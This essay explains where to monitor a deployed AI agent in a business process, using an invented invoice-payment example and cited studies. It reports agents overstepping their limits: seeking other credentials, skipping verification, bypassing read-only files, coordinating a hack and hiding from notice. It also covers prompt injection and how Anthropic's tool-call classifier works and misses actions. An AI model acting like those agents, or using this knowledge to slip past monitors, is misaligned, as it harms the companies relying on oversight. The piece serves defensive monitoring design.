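# Where in a Workflow to Monitor a Deployed AI Agent

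## What can be watched when an agent runs a business process

AI agents now do work that companies used to give to clerks, analysts and programmers. They read documents, update records, write to customers and suppliers, and move money. A busy agent takes more actions in a day than anyone at the company could read, so monitoring it starts with choosing where to look. Misconduct that is obvious at one point in a process can be invisible at another, and every check takes staff time, slows the process or adds computing fees.

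### Agents, tool calls and runs

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running code, changing records or sending messages. Unlike a chatbot, it works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy essay by the company that makes the Claude models, describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until the agent finishes the task or needs a person. In its example, Claude handles an expense claim by transcribing photographs of receipts, picking out the amounts and vendors, sorting the expenses into categories and submitting them through the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may find that it has no figure for the cap and check with the user before fetching the expense policy and trying again.

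A conventional payment program follows the same steps every time, so its owners can list in advance most of the places where it might go wrong. This is harder with an agent, which chooses its steps as it goes. Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment where it runs. Each is a possible point of oversight. A company that rents its model from a developer has little control over the model itself but much more over the other three parts.

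A tool call is one request by the agent to use a tool, such as "release payment" or "send email". A run, which researchers also call a trajectory, is everything the agent does on one task. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of agents in industrial workflows, divides a run into steps and each step into a thought (the agent's reasoning), an action (the tool call) and an observation (what the tool returned).

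Anyone monitoring an agent can follow a whole run only if its individual tool calls are linked. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents for risk and autonomy. They could not link those calls into sessions, so they could not tell how single actions built up into longer stretches of behaviour. A company that logs its own agent's calls without tying them to a task has the same limitation.

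### An invented supplier-payment workflow

The company in this example and all its figures are invented. Its agent handles 10,000 supplier invoices a month, or 500 each working day. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and releases payment. It puts odd cases in an exception queue, where they wait for a person. It also makes about 200 changes a month to suppliers' bank details and writes to suppliers when something is missing or in dispute.

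Each of these activities is a possible monitoring point, meaning a place in the workflow where the company can attach a monitor. The monitor may be a rule, a statistical test, an AI model or a person. It checks the agent's behaviour for signs of misbehaviour, meaning actions the company has not authorised.

In an older finance department, several people would have shared this work and checked one another. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), an article in the payments trade press, warns that an agent able to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments can combine those separate controls in one identity. The invented company has this problem because the same agent changes a supplier's bank account and pays into it, with no second person to question the new account number.

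The choice among these points depends on how soon each one shows trouble and how much it costs to monitor. Having a person read everything is impractical. At three minutes per invoice, reading 500 invoices a day would take 25 hours, so the company would need more than three full-time staff to redo the work it bought the agent to take over.

### Gates and after-the-fact review

A monitor can act as a gate that must approve an action before it happens, or it can review actions afterwards. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, has a gate in its "auto mode", where a second model checks the riskier tool calls before they run. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how the leading AI companies review the actions of their own internal agents after the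 fact. Monitor models read the transcripts and flag suspicious activity, then human reviewers judge the flagged activity and decide on a response.

Auditors distinguished preventive from detective controls long before AI agents existed. The University of Exeter's *Risk and control types* describes a preventive control as a hard stop, such as a system permission that keeps unauthorised people out, and a detective control as one that identifies a breach and needs a corrective control to follow it up. The US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal agencies, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), emphasises prioritising preventive controls. GovCWiki's *Types of Internal Controls* explains that, for payments, this is because pursuing money after it has left takes time and expense, and the outcome is uncertain.

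Gates hold up the work, and people who use agents seem to lose patience with them. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That may suit programming, where people can test the output, better than finance, where an error may look exactly like correct work.

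Both a gate, which checks an action before it happens, and a review, which checks it afterward, can come before the harm the company wants to prevent. Suppose the agent wrongly changes a supplier's bank account on Monday, and the next payment to that supplier is due on Friday. Someone who reviews Monday's changes on Tuesday is still three days ahead of the loss, while a gate on the payment would come four days after the wrong change. When the delay between an action and its harm is longer than a review takes, review can prevent most of the harm a gate would, without delaying the process.

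### Four sources of misbehaviour

Anthropic's account of auto mode lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, outside content manipulates it, or it pursues its own goal. The article says the defence in all four cases is to block the action. That is right for a gate, but the cause matters when deciding where to look first.

An overeager agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes further than the person would have allowed. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent encountered a login error in the middle of a task and, instead of asking for permission, searched settings and configuration files for another credential that might work. Trying to obtain or use more access than the task came with is called permission escalation. Similarly, in the supplier workflow, the system might block payment of an invoice because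 no purchase order exists, and the agent might get around the block by creating the order itself. The finished payment would look fine, but the block and the agent's next action would reveal the problem. Overeagerness will therefore often show first around blocked actions and requests for access.

An honest mistake may not trigger a refusal. The agent misjudges what it is touching, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy. In what seems to be another such case from the log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. In payments, an agent might book an invoice from one Harding Ltd to a different Harding Ltd. It has every permission it needs, so nothing blocks it, and a log of permission requests would not show the error. The first sign is a disagreement between two records, perhaps an address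 on the invoice that does not match the supplier file, which would show up at the matching step or in the exception queue.

An agent can be manipulated through the material it reads. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, a web page or a file, and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. The text of the incoming document can contain evidence of this before the agent has done anything. A plain fraudulent letter asking for payment to a new account is harder to detect because it contains no hidden instruction. It deceives an agent much as it would a clerk, and the first solid evidence may be the resulting change of bank details.

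The evidence on whether agents pursue goals of their own has changed quickly. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, then judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside four leading AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. By August, METR was reporting in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on OpenAI agents that had coordinated a multi-day hack of another company.

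An agent can pursue its own aim without meeting a refusal or reading planted text, and each of its steps may look ordinary, so the evidence may appear only in the run as a whole. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work for very long periods could take steps that looked acceptable individually but together led somewhere nobody would have approved. OpenAI responded in part with a monitor that reads the whole run as it unfolds and can pause it. That model was pursuing a task people had given it, by means they had not allowed, so overeagerness in long runs may also be visible only across the whole run.

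METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and tried to avoid notice. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That conclusion rests on incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe ones that companies missed or kept to themselves.

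### Four measures of a monitor

Suppose 10 of the invented company's 200 bank changes in a month are bad, a number set high to keep the arithmetic easy. A monitor flags 8 of the 10 bad changes and 19 of the 190 good ones.

- The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that the monitor flags: 19 of 190, or 10%.
- The miss rate is the share of bad actions that it lets through: 2 of 10, or 20%.
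- Precision is the share of its alarms that are real: 8 of 27, or about 30%.
- Detection delay is the time from the first bad step to the first alarm: if the agent enters a fraudster's account on 3 March and the first alarm is the real supplier's complaint on 14 April, the delay is 42 days.

Engineers usually call the first two the false positive rate and the false negative rate. Precision is easy to misjudge because it depends on how common misbehaviour is as well as on the monitor. If only one change in the 200 is bad, the same monitor raises about 20 false alarms for an expected 0.8 real ones, and its precision drops to about 4%. The person reading the alarms may well stop taking them seriously. The miss rate is hard to measure because a missed action raises no alarm. A company can estimate it with seeded tests, in which it places known bad cases in the workflow and checks whether the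 monitors catch them.

Losses from late detection are easiest to see in fraud by people. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) draws on 2,402 cases from 143 countries. According to Porte Brown's summary of the findings, *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, the median scheme lasted 12 months. The median loss was $40,000 for schemes that ended within six months and $1.12 million for those that ran for more than five years. Some of that gap must reflect who commits the long frauds, not just the delay. An agent also works at a different pace from an embezzler. If the invented company's agent starts matching one invoice in fifty incorrectly, it makes 10 bad payments a day and 200 by the end of the month.

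### The last step before harm and the earliest sign of trouble

In the earlier example, suppose that a fraudster's email prompted the agent to change the supplier's account on the morning of 3 March, and that the agent released the next payment to that supplier on 12 March. The release is the last step before harm, so a check there can stop the loss whatever went wrong earlier. But at that point a monitor sees a known supplier, a matched invoice, a normal amount and the account number on file. The payment looks normal because everything unusual happened nine days earlier.

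*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all of the computer's settings instead and leaked live passwords. The leak did the harm, but the assistant's first unusual act was reading far more than the job required. The missing file came earlier but would make a poor alarm, because missing files are common.

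Payment errors followed this pattern before companies used agents. *Apexanalytix report says overpayments start beyond AP* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a vendor's study of more than 400 million invoices. The vendor argues that many overpayments begin outside the finance team, in the gaps between purchasing, logistics and accounting systems. Duplicate payments made up 18% of the losses, and payments on cancelled invoices, contracts or services made up another 14%. In the second group, the payment team may have correctly processed a record that someone elsewhere failed to update.

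Research on failed agent runs supports the same conclusion. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 published failures of systems in which several agents share a task. Faults entered early, often before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. In most of the runs, the record already contained evidence that would have stopped the failure if an agent had used it. Faults were detected in a third of the runs, but detection never led to a repair. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also found that first errors cluster early and that accuracy does not recover afterwards. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) suggests that this happens because an agent that makes an unverified assumption at its second step builds the later steps on it. The final output may show little sign of the error, so *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises companies to set alerts on the run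 itself, such as for repeated failed steps or unusual sequences of tool calls.

A collection of failures cannot establish that monitors belong as early as possible, because it does not show how often the same early oddities turn up in runs that end well, where flagging them would be a false alarm. *AgentForesight* (2026), which presents an AI auditor for runs in progress, argues that decisive errors typically come late and look just like steps from which the agents could still recover. In its worked example, a mathematics problem, the decisive error came at step 6, but two general-purpose models raised the alarm at steps 3 and 4. This single example was chosen to show off the new auditor, but the difficulty it illustrates is real.

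These findings conflict less than they seem to. A fault can enter at step 3 and stay correctable until step 6, and a monitor that flags it at step 3 leaves more time to correct it but relies on weaker evidence. At the invented company, nearly every supplier who emails about a new bank account is telling the truth, so an alarm on each such email would come early but usually be false. A check at release comes late, but it can use much better evidence if someone has given the monitor access to records showing that the account number is nine days old and that the request for it came by email.

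## Listing the points and estimating what a check at each is worth

A company choosing between an early check with weak evidence and a late check with better evidence should list both, with an estimate of what each is worth. The list should start from what the agent has done, because a process diagram drawn before the agent was deployed shows only the steps people expected.

### Tracing runs and listing the points

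The work starts with about a month of logs in which every tool call is labeled with its task number. A computer should count the calls of each kind across the whole log, because someone who reads only a sample is likely to miss rare ones. If the agent takes an unusual route once in 500 runs, a person reading 100 random runs has an 18% chance of seeing it and would need to read about 1,500 for a 95% chance. Someone can then read a few whole runs for each kind of call, including runs that failed and runs that a person had to finish.

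Logs cover only what the agent has done so far, so the invented company should also go through the agent's permissions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses the term "action-space" for the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. If the company's agent has permission to create purchase orders, for example, the list should include that action even if the agent has never taken it.

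IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which means mapping how untrusted data can move through the workflow. In the March example, the map would follow the fraudster's account number from the email to the supplier's record and on to the payment. Someone could ask at any of those points where the number came from.

The company then lists every point where an action does at least one of four things: it changes a record, spends money, leaves the company or uses new access. Most tool calls drop out at this stage, because they only look something up or calculate. For each point that remains, the company notes the volume, whether it can reverse the action, the possible loss, the evidence a monitor could see there, and the time left before harm. The invented company's list might begin like this, with all figures invented:

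| Point | Actions a month | Reversible? | Possible loss | Visible evidence | Time left before harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an invoice to an order | 10,000 | Until payment | The invoice amount | Invoice, order, delivery record | Often weeks |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | 200 | Until the next payment | €8,000 on average | Old and new account, the request, how it arrived | Often days |
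| Releasing a payment | 10,000 | Rarely | The payment amount | Payee, amount, account on file | None after release |
| Writing to a supplier | 1,500 | No | A leak or an unwanted promise | Recipient, text, attachments | None after sending |
| Using new access | 40 | The access, yes; what the agent did with it, perhaps not | Depends on the system | The request, the task, any earlier refusal | Minutes to days |

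The reversibility column should say whether an action can be undone and by when. A clerk can restore an old account number in seconds, but that won't recover a payment already sent to the new one. IMDA makes a similar point about changes that trigger later obligations, such as a contract or a sale. The evidence column should list only evidence the monitor can access. For example, a payment monitor can't use the email that requested a bank change if it has no access to the mail server.

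Sometimes the traces show that it is too early to estimate what a check is worth. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested an early-stage agent system on an audit procedure that includes looking for liabilities a company has failed to record. They ran it 220 times on 120 bundles of synthetic documents, planting errors in a controlled way. Their monitors could not tell the runs with planted errors from those without, because the system's stages did not fit together properly and the resulting defects hid the errors in individual tasks. One monitor, which examined how the stages connected, found the same gap in every run.

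Boston and colleagues knew beforehand that the system was defective, and they report no data from live deployments, so their experiment cannot show how common this is. It could happen at the invented company if the purchasing system exported dates in a format the agent misread, so that one invoice in five failed to match its order. A monitor for mismatches would then flag 2,000 invoices a month, and a dozen invoices booked to the wrong supplier would be hard to find among them. It makes sense to fix the date format before estimating the monitor's catch rate.

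### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic's February 2026 study of tool calls gives a rough estimate of how many agent actions are irreversible. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 calls from the company's public API, which other businesses use to build Claude into their products. Claude then classified each call based on its content and the surrounding instructions and conversation. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Of all the calls, about 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

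A gate on every irreversible action would have held up only 0.8% of the calls in the study, but the share could be higher in a finance department. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls and finance for no more than a few percentage points, and programmers can usually undo an edit to a file. The researchers also sampled calls rather than agents, so an agent that edits files all day affects the figure far more than one that makes a single payment. If the invented company's agent makes ten tool calls per invoice, one of them a payment, then payments alone are 10% of its calls, more than twelve times the study's share.

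Because the researchers could not link one call to the next, a change to a supplier's bank details would look like an ordinary edit to a record, and a classifier would probably label it reversible. The change becomes irreversible when the next payment goes out, in a separate call on another day. The share of calls labeled irreversible can therefore be low even when many other calls lead to irreversible actions.

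The figure for human involvement is an upper bound. The researchers checked Claude's answers by hand and saw that it was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but it sometimes found one where there was none. Some human involvement could also go uncounted, because a customer may review an agent's work later in a system Anthropic cannot see. The researchers could not separate live work from tests, so they do not know whether the financial trades in the data took place. All the calls came from one provider's customers, in late 2025 and early 2026.

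People were also less often involved in harder work, with some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Anthropic's researchers suggest that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may bring harder tasks. IMDA lists complexity among the factors that make an agent's errors more likely. If both the figures and IMDA are right, people tend to be less often involved where mistakes are more likely, and a company should check which steps in its own process its staff actually monitor.

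### What official guidance names as checkpoints

IMDA tells organisations to define checkpoints that need a person's approval and suggests four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or anything that may create a liability;
- irreversible actions, with permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments as the examples;
- unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside the scope of its work;
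- actions that users choose for themselves, such as purchases above a set amount.

In its advice on logging, IMDA says to give priority to high-risk activities such as updates to database records and financial transactions.

If the invented company applied the list literally, the second item alone would send 10,000 payments and 1,500 messages to a person every month. At three minutes each, that is 575 hours of approvals. IMDA itself accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, so the list is more useful for finding candidates than as a set of instructions. Bank-detail changes are easy to overlook because they fall under editing sensitive data, and a manager looking for irreversible actions would miss them.

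Dayos, a company in the framework that sells business automation software, went further and scored its actions. Before replacing its own IT help desk system with an agent, it asked three questions about every type of request: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the work at each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them biweekly. For another 30%, such as updates to the chart of accounts, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. People handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

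Dayos's third question is a useful addition, since there is little point in assigning a check to someone who could not judge the work. But its categories can overlap, because the agent handles access requests alone and may not modify permissions, yet granting access will often mean modifying a permission. Presumably Dayos has a rule for telling the two apart. A company copying the scheme would need one too, based on what the access allows rather than on the name of the ticket. The case study is evidence that a company can sort its actions this way, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how well the sorting works.

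Financial supervisors have been slower to name particular points. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a paper on Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to a law firm's summary, Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), the proposal covers what an agent has authority to do, how the institution assesses a proposed action before it happens, and what records the institution keeps for later review. Fintech News Singapore lists initiating payments, submitting trading orders and approving credit applications as examples of the actions covered. Another law firm's note, Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), says the emphasis is on real-time checks because agents act too fast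 for people to step in.

SAFR is therefore a design for gates that banks have no duty to adopt. Baker McKenzie points out that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. MAS set out those expectations in separate guidelines issued on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that the guidelines apply to every financial institution and every form of AI. They take effect in October 2027, with some sections following by October 2028, and they leave each institution to work out how to meet them. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would help.

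*Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports that MAS also plans a common "know your agent" protocol, with which a bank could check the identity and authority of a customer's agent. A company whose suppliers send agents to chase invoices would also list the point where those agents contact it.

### The value of a monitor

Guidance of this kind cannot tell the invented company whether to watch payments or bank-detail changes, since both qualify. For that it needs an estimate of what each monitor is worth over a month:

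*value of a monitor = sum over failure types of (frequency × chance of catching × loss still avoidable at that point) − checking cost − review cost*

The frequency is how often the failure happens, which is higher than how often anyone finds it. If last year's checks found eight bad bank changes a month, and seeded tests suggest that those checks catch 80% of bad changes, ten a month is a better estimate than eight.

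The chance of catching a failure is one minus the miss rate, which has to include misses by the person who reads the alarm. If a monitor flags 90% of the bad changes and reviewers recognise 90% of those as bad, the company catches 81%. The company also needs a separate estimate for each failure type. Boston and colleagues warn that a system with an average accuracy of 87% may do well on routine cases and fail unpredictably on the complex ones that carry the most risk, and an average catch rate can mislead in the same way.

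The monitor's position determines how much loss is still avoidable. If a reviewer rejects a bad bank change before the next payment, the company saves the whole €8,000. If the reviewer doesn't find the bad payment until the morning after its release, the company saves only what the bank can recover, say a quarter, or €2,000. The same eight catches are then worth €16,000 a month instead of €64,000, although the monitor is just as accurate.

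Checking cost is the price of running the monitor on every action at the point, such as the fee for an AI model to read each one. Review cost is the price of handling alarms, both real and false. For a gate, review cost should include the cost of delay, such as a late fee on a good payment held for review.

This is an expected-value calculation, so it treats ten losses of €8,000 as equal to one loss of €80,000. A company that could not survive the larger loss should give it extra weight. Engineers use a related method to rank failures, which Boston and colleagues adapt to agents by combining severity, probability and exposure. Ranking failures does not determine where to check for them, because a frequent and severe failure may leave no evidence at a given point.

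### Precision and the base rate

The review cost depends on the number of alarms, which a company can work out from how common misbehaviour is. Suppose a monitor checks *N* actions and a share *p* of them, the base rate, is bad. Write *c* for the chance of catching a bad action and *f* for the false alarm rate. The monitor raises *N × p × c* real alarms and *N × (1 − p) × f* false ones. Dividing the real alarms by all of them cancels *N*:

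*precision = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)*

The same relation is easier to use as odds. The odds that an alarm is real are the odds that an action at that point is bad, multiplied by *c/f*. For a monitor that catches 80% of bad actions and flags 1% of good ones, *c/f* is 80. Among the invented company's payments, 10 are bad and 9,990 are good, so the odds that a payment is bad are 1 to 999. An alarm raises them to 80 to 999, which is a precision of about 7%. Among the bank-detail changes, 10 are bad and 190 are good, so the odds start at 1 to 19. An alarm raises them to 80 to 19, which is a precision of about 81%.

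The monitor is the same in both calculations, but the bad cases make up a larger share of 200 actions than of 10,000. To reach 81% precision on payments with the same catch rate, the company would need a monitor with a false alarm rate of about 0.02%, roughly one-fiftieth of the current rate.

### Payments compared with bank-detail changes

In a full comparison for the invented company, there are ten bad bank-detail changes a month, and each leads to one bad payment and a loss of €8,000. One monitor would check every payment as a gate. The other would check every bank-detail change, and reviewers would finish before the supplier's next payment. Both monitors catch 80% of the bad cases and have a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 10% in the earlier example. Each check costs €0.02 and each review costs €10.

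| | All payments | Bank-detail changes |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked | 10,000 | 200 |
| Real alarms | 8 | 8 |
| False alarms | 99.9 | 1.9 |
| All alarms | about 108 | about 10 |
| Precision | 7% | 81% |
| Checking cost | €200 | €4 |
| Review cost | €1,079 | €99 |
| Total cost | €1,279 | €103 |
| Loss avoided | €64,000 | €64,000 |
| Net value | €62,721 | €63,897 |

Monitoring payments costs twelve times as much, but the two monitors differ in net value by only €1,176, or less than 2%. Both save many times what they cost, and a slight error in the assumptions could reverse their ranking. Each percentage point of catch rate is worth about €800 a month, so the payment monitor would come out ahead if it caught 82% of the bad cases instead of 80%. The company would need thousands of seeded tests to measure a difference that small.

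The stronger reasons to prefer the bank-detail monitor are the reviewers' attention and the time it leaves them. Someone reviewing the payment alarms would read twelve or thirteen false ones for every real one. If that person got used to dismissing alarms and dismissed two of the eight real ones, the company would lose €16,000, far more than either monitor's total cost. Reviewers of the bank-detail alarms would see about ten a month, most of them real, so they would have good reason to take each one seriously.

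The bank-detail monitor also warns earlier. In the March example, an alarm on the day of the change would have left nine days to call the supplier on a number the company already had. A gate on the payment would raise the alarm on the day the money was due, so a false alarm would delay payment to an honest supplier.

Giving both monitors the same catch rate probably overestimates the payment monitor, which would need the account's history to do as well as a monitor that sees the old number, the new number and the request.

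### Failures that never pass the narrow point

The bank-detail monitor does well because it watches a narrow point, one that few actions pass through but many of the bad ones do. It can't catch failures that don't pass through that point.

Some losses never involve a new account number. An agent may pay an invoice twice, pay the wrong amount or pay on a cancelled order, all to the correct account. The vendor's invoice study described earlier found losses of this kind. Suppose the invented company also has 20 such payments a month, with an average loss of €1,500, and the payment monitor catches 80% of them as well. Its net value rises to about €86,560. The bank-detail monitor's net value stays at €63,897, so it is now clearly the worse choice.

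The payment monitor would not have to be nearly that good at finding them. If it caught only two of the 20, it would still be worth about €1,800 more than the other monitor. Even one extra bad payment a month is enough to reverse their ranking if the loss is more than about €1,480 and the monitor has an 80% chance of catching it. The company could run both monitors, but for bad bank changes the second would add only the ones the first had missed.

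Other failures involve a new account number that enters the supplier file by a different path. The agent may set up a new supplier instead of editing an existing one, or a colleague may import records from a business the company has just bought. If three of the ten bad account numbers arrive in new supplier records, a monitor on changes to existing records checks only the other seven and catches 5.6 of them on average. Its net value drops by about €19,000 to roughly €44,700.

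Once someone notices this gap, fixing it costs little. If the company sets up 50 new suppliers a month, having the monitor check those records too raises the total cost from €103 to about €109 and recovers the lost value. The company should therefore define the point as any event that makes an account number payable, instead of naming it after one form or tool. Taint tracing helps find the other paths because it works back from the payment through every source of the account number.

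### Guessed frequencies

Ten bad changes a month was a convenient number, and a real company would have to guess its own. The next table changes only that number in the invented comparison.

| Bad changes | Payments: precision | Payments: net value a month | Bank details: precision | Bank details: net value a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a month | 7% | €62,721 | 81% | €63,897 |
| 1 a month | 0.8% | €5,192 | 29% | €6,368 |
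| 1 a year | 0.07% | −€667 | 3% | €509 |

The gap between the two monitors is €1,176 in every row, which is the cost of checking 9,800 extra good payments and reviewing the 98 false alarms they produce. This cost does not depend on how many changes are bad, so a wrong guess about that number cannot change which monitor is better, as long as every failure passes both points and both monitors catch the same share.

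Whether the payment monitor is worth having depends on how often bad changes occur. It breaks even at a little over two a year, and below that it costs more than it saves. The bank-detail monitor is so cheap that one bad change in 22 years would cover its cost. When nobody knows the frequency, a check with a very low break-even point is a safe choice because the company does not need a good estimate to justify it.

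Precision falls for both monitors as bad changes become rarer. With one bad change a year, even the bank-detail monitor raises about 30 false alarms for each real one, but it raises only two alarms a month, which a reviewer can still read carefully. The payment monitor raises 100 alarms a month, with about 1,500 false alarms for each real one.

A clean record leaves the frequency of bad changes more uncertain than managers may expect. Suppose the invented company's checks catch 80% of bad bank changes and found none in twelve months. If bad changes occur independently and at a steady rate, the company would still have a 5% chance of finding none in a year if the true rate were about one every three months. At that rate, the payment monitor would more than cover its cost.

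The size of the loss matters as much as the frequency. If each bad change lost the company €80,000 instead of €8,000, the payment monitor would break even at one bad change every four and a half years. Finance staff can usually estimate the loss better than the frequency, because they know what the company pays its largest suppliers and how many payments would go out before one of them complained.

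## Permission requests and blocked actions

Uses of new access are the least frequent actions on the invented company's list, at about 40 a month, and they can give the earliest warning. An agent that meets an obstacle often looks for a way past it, such as another credential, a wider role or a way to skip a check. At that stage it has usually done no damage. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with a flag that skipped verification. Any harm would have come from the deployment, but the added flag was visible before that.

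### How agents respond to obstacles

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) measured how often agents get around blocks. Lim and Neo cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had an AI model play the user and the computer from there, steering three recent models toward an obstacle. In one scenario, the system rejected the agent's credential while a colleague's credential lay in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100. In another, the file the agent needed to edit was read-only, and the models got around the protection in 87 to 94 sessions out of 100.

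The first figure is probably too low, because in some sessions the agent never came across the credential. The gap is still large, and one likely reason is that a read-only file can look like a fault to repair. Lim and Neo tested this by adding a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Two of the models then always followed the rule, while the third still broke it in 13 of 100 sessions.

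Without the rule, an alarm on every bypassed lock would have gone off in nearly every session, and a reviewer could not have told a repair from a violation. The rule would make alarms far rarer and limit them to actions the company had clearly forbidden. A company should therefore write down what is off limits before it starts counting attempts to reach it.

### How Anthropic's classifier checks a tool call

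Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, sorts each tool call before it runs. Calls that only read or search pass without a check. So do calls the user has allowed by rule, although auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would permit any program to run. Edits to files inside the project also pass, because programmers can review and undo them through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests, calls to outside services and requests to start another agent.

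The classifier, a second AI model, works in two stages. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the call, the call runs. Otherwise, the second stage reasons step by step about the same input before deciding. The second stage needs less computation than it otherwise would because the system has already processed nearly all of that input.

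Both stages apply more than 20 default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security or bypassing review. A company can add its own rules, exceptions and list of trusted systems. The classifier must also decide whether the user authorised the action. By default, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not permit a mass deletion.

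The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. It removed the results because hostile instructions usually arrive that way, and a separate screen checks them. When Anthropic's engineers included both, the classifier did worse on their test of overeager actions. When they gave it only the tool calls, it missed the fewest bad actions but blocked things users had plainly requested. Under the chosen design, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

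Delegation needs its own checks. When Claude hands part of a task to a second agent, that agent treats the instructions as if they came from a user, so everything in them would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instructions at the handover and can block them. When the work comes back, the classifier reviews everything the second agent did, in case something the agent read manipulated it, but this review only attaches a warning.

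The system has changed since March. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier stopped more dangerous commands than human testers did, and describes "hard deny" rules that block an action even when a user asks for it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that by 12 November interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

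Anthropic's March results show what the second stage gains and loses:

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only calls that the first has flagged, so it can cancel alarms but never add one. Suppose 10 of 10,000 checked calls are bad. The first stage alone would catch about nine of them and raise about 849 false alarms, for a precision of 1%. Adding the second stage would reduce the catches to about eight and the false alarms to 40, raising precision to 17%.

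At the invented company's figures of €8,000 per loss and €10 per review, the lost catch is worth about €8,300 and the saved reviews about €8,100, so the trade is nearly even. Reviewers' limited attention favors using two stages, as it favored the bank-detail monitor. If a single loss were much larger, the company might do better to pay people to read all of the first stage's alarms.

The 52 overeager actions are a small sample, drawn from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may have missed a larger share of those.

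### Why the classifier misjudges consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but allowed it on the basis of consent that did not cover it. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of one similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

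Vague requests make this much worse. In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode on 128 tasks with deliberately ambiguous targets, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" when several people had stale jobs (*Measuring the Permission Gate*). Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. Some were types of action that it doesn't check, but its classifier also missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did check. Ji and colleagues caution that their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from ordinary work.

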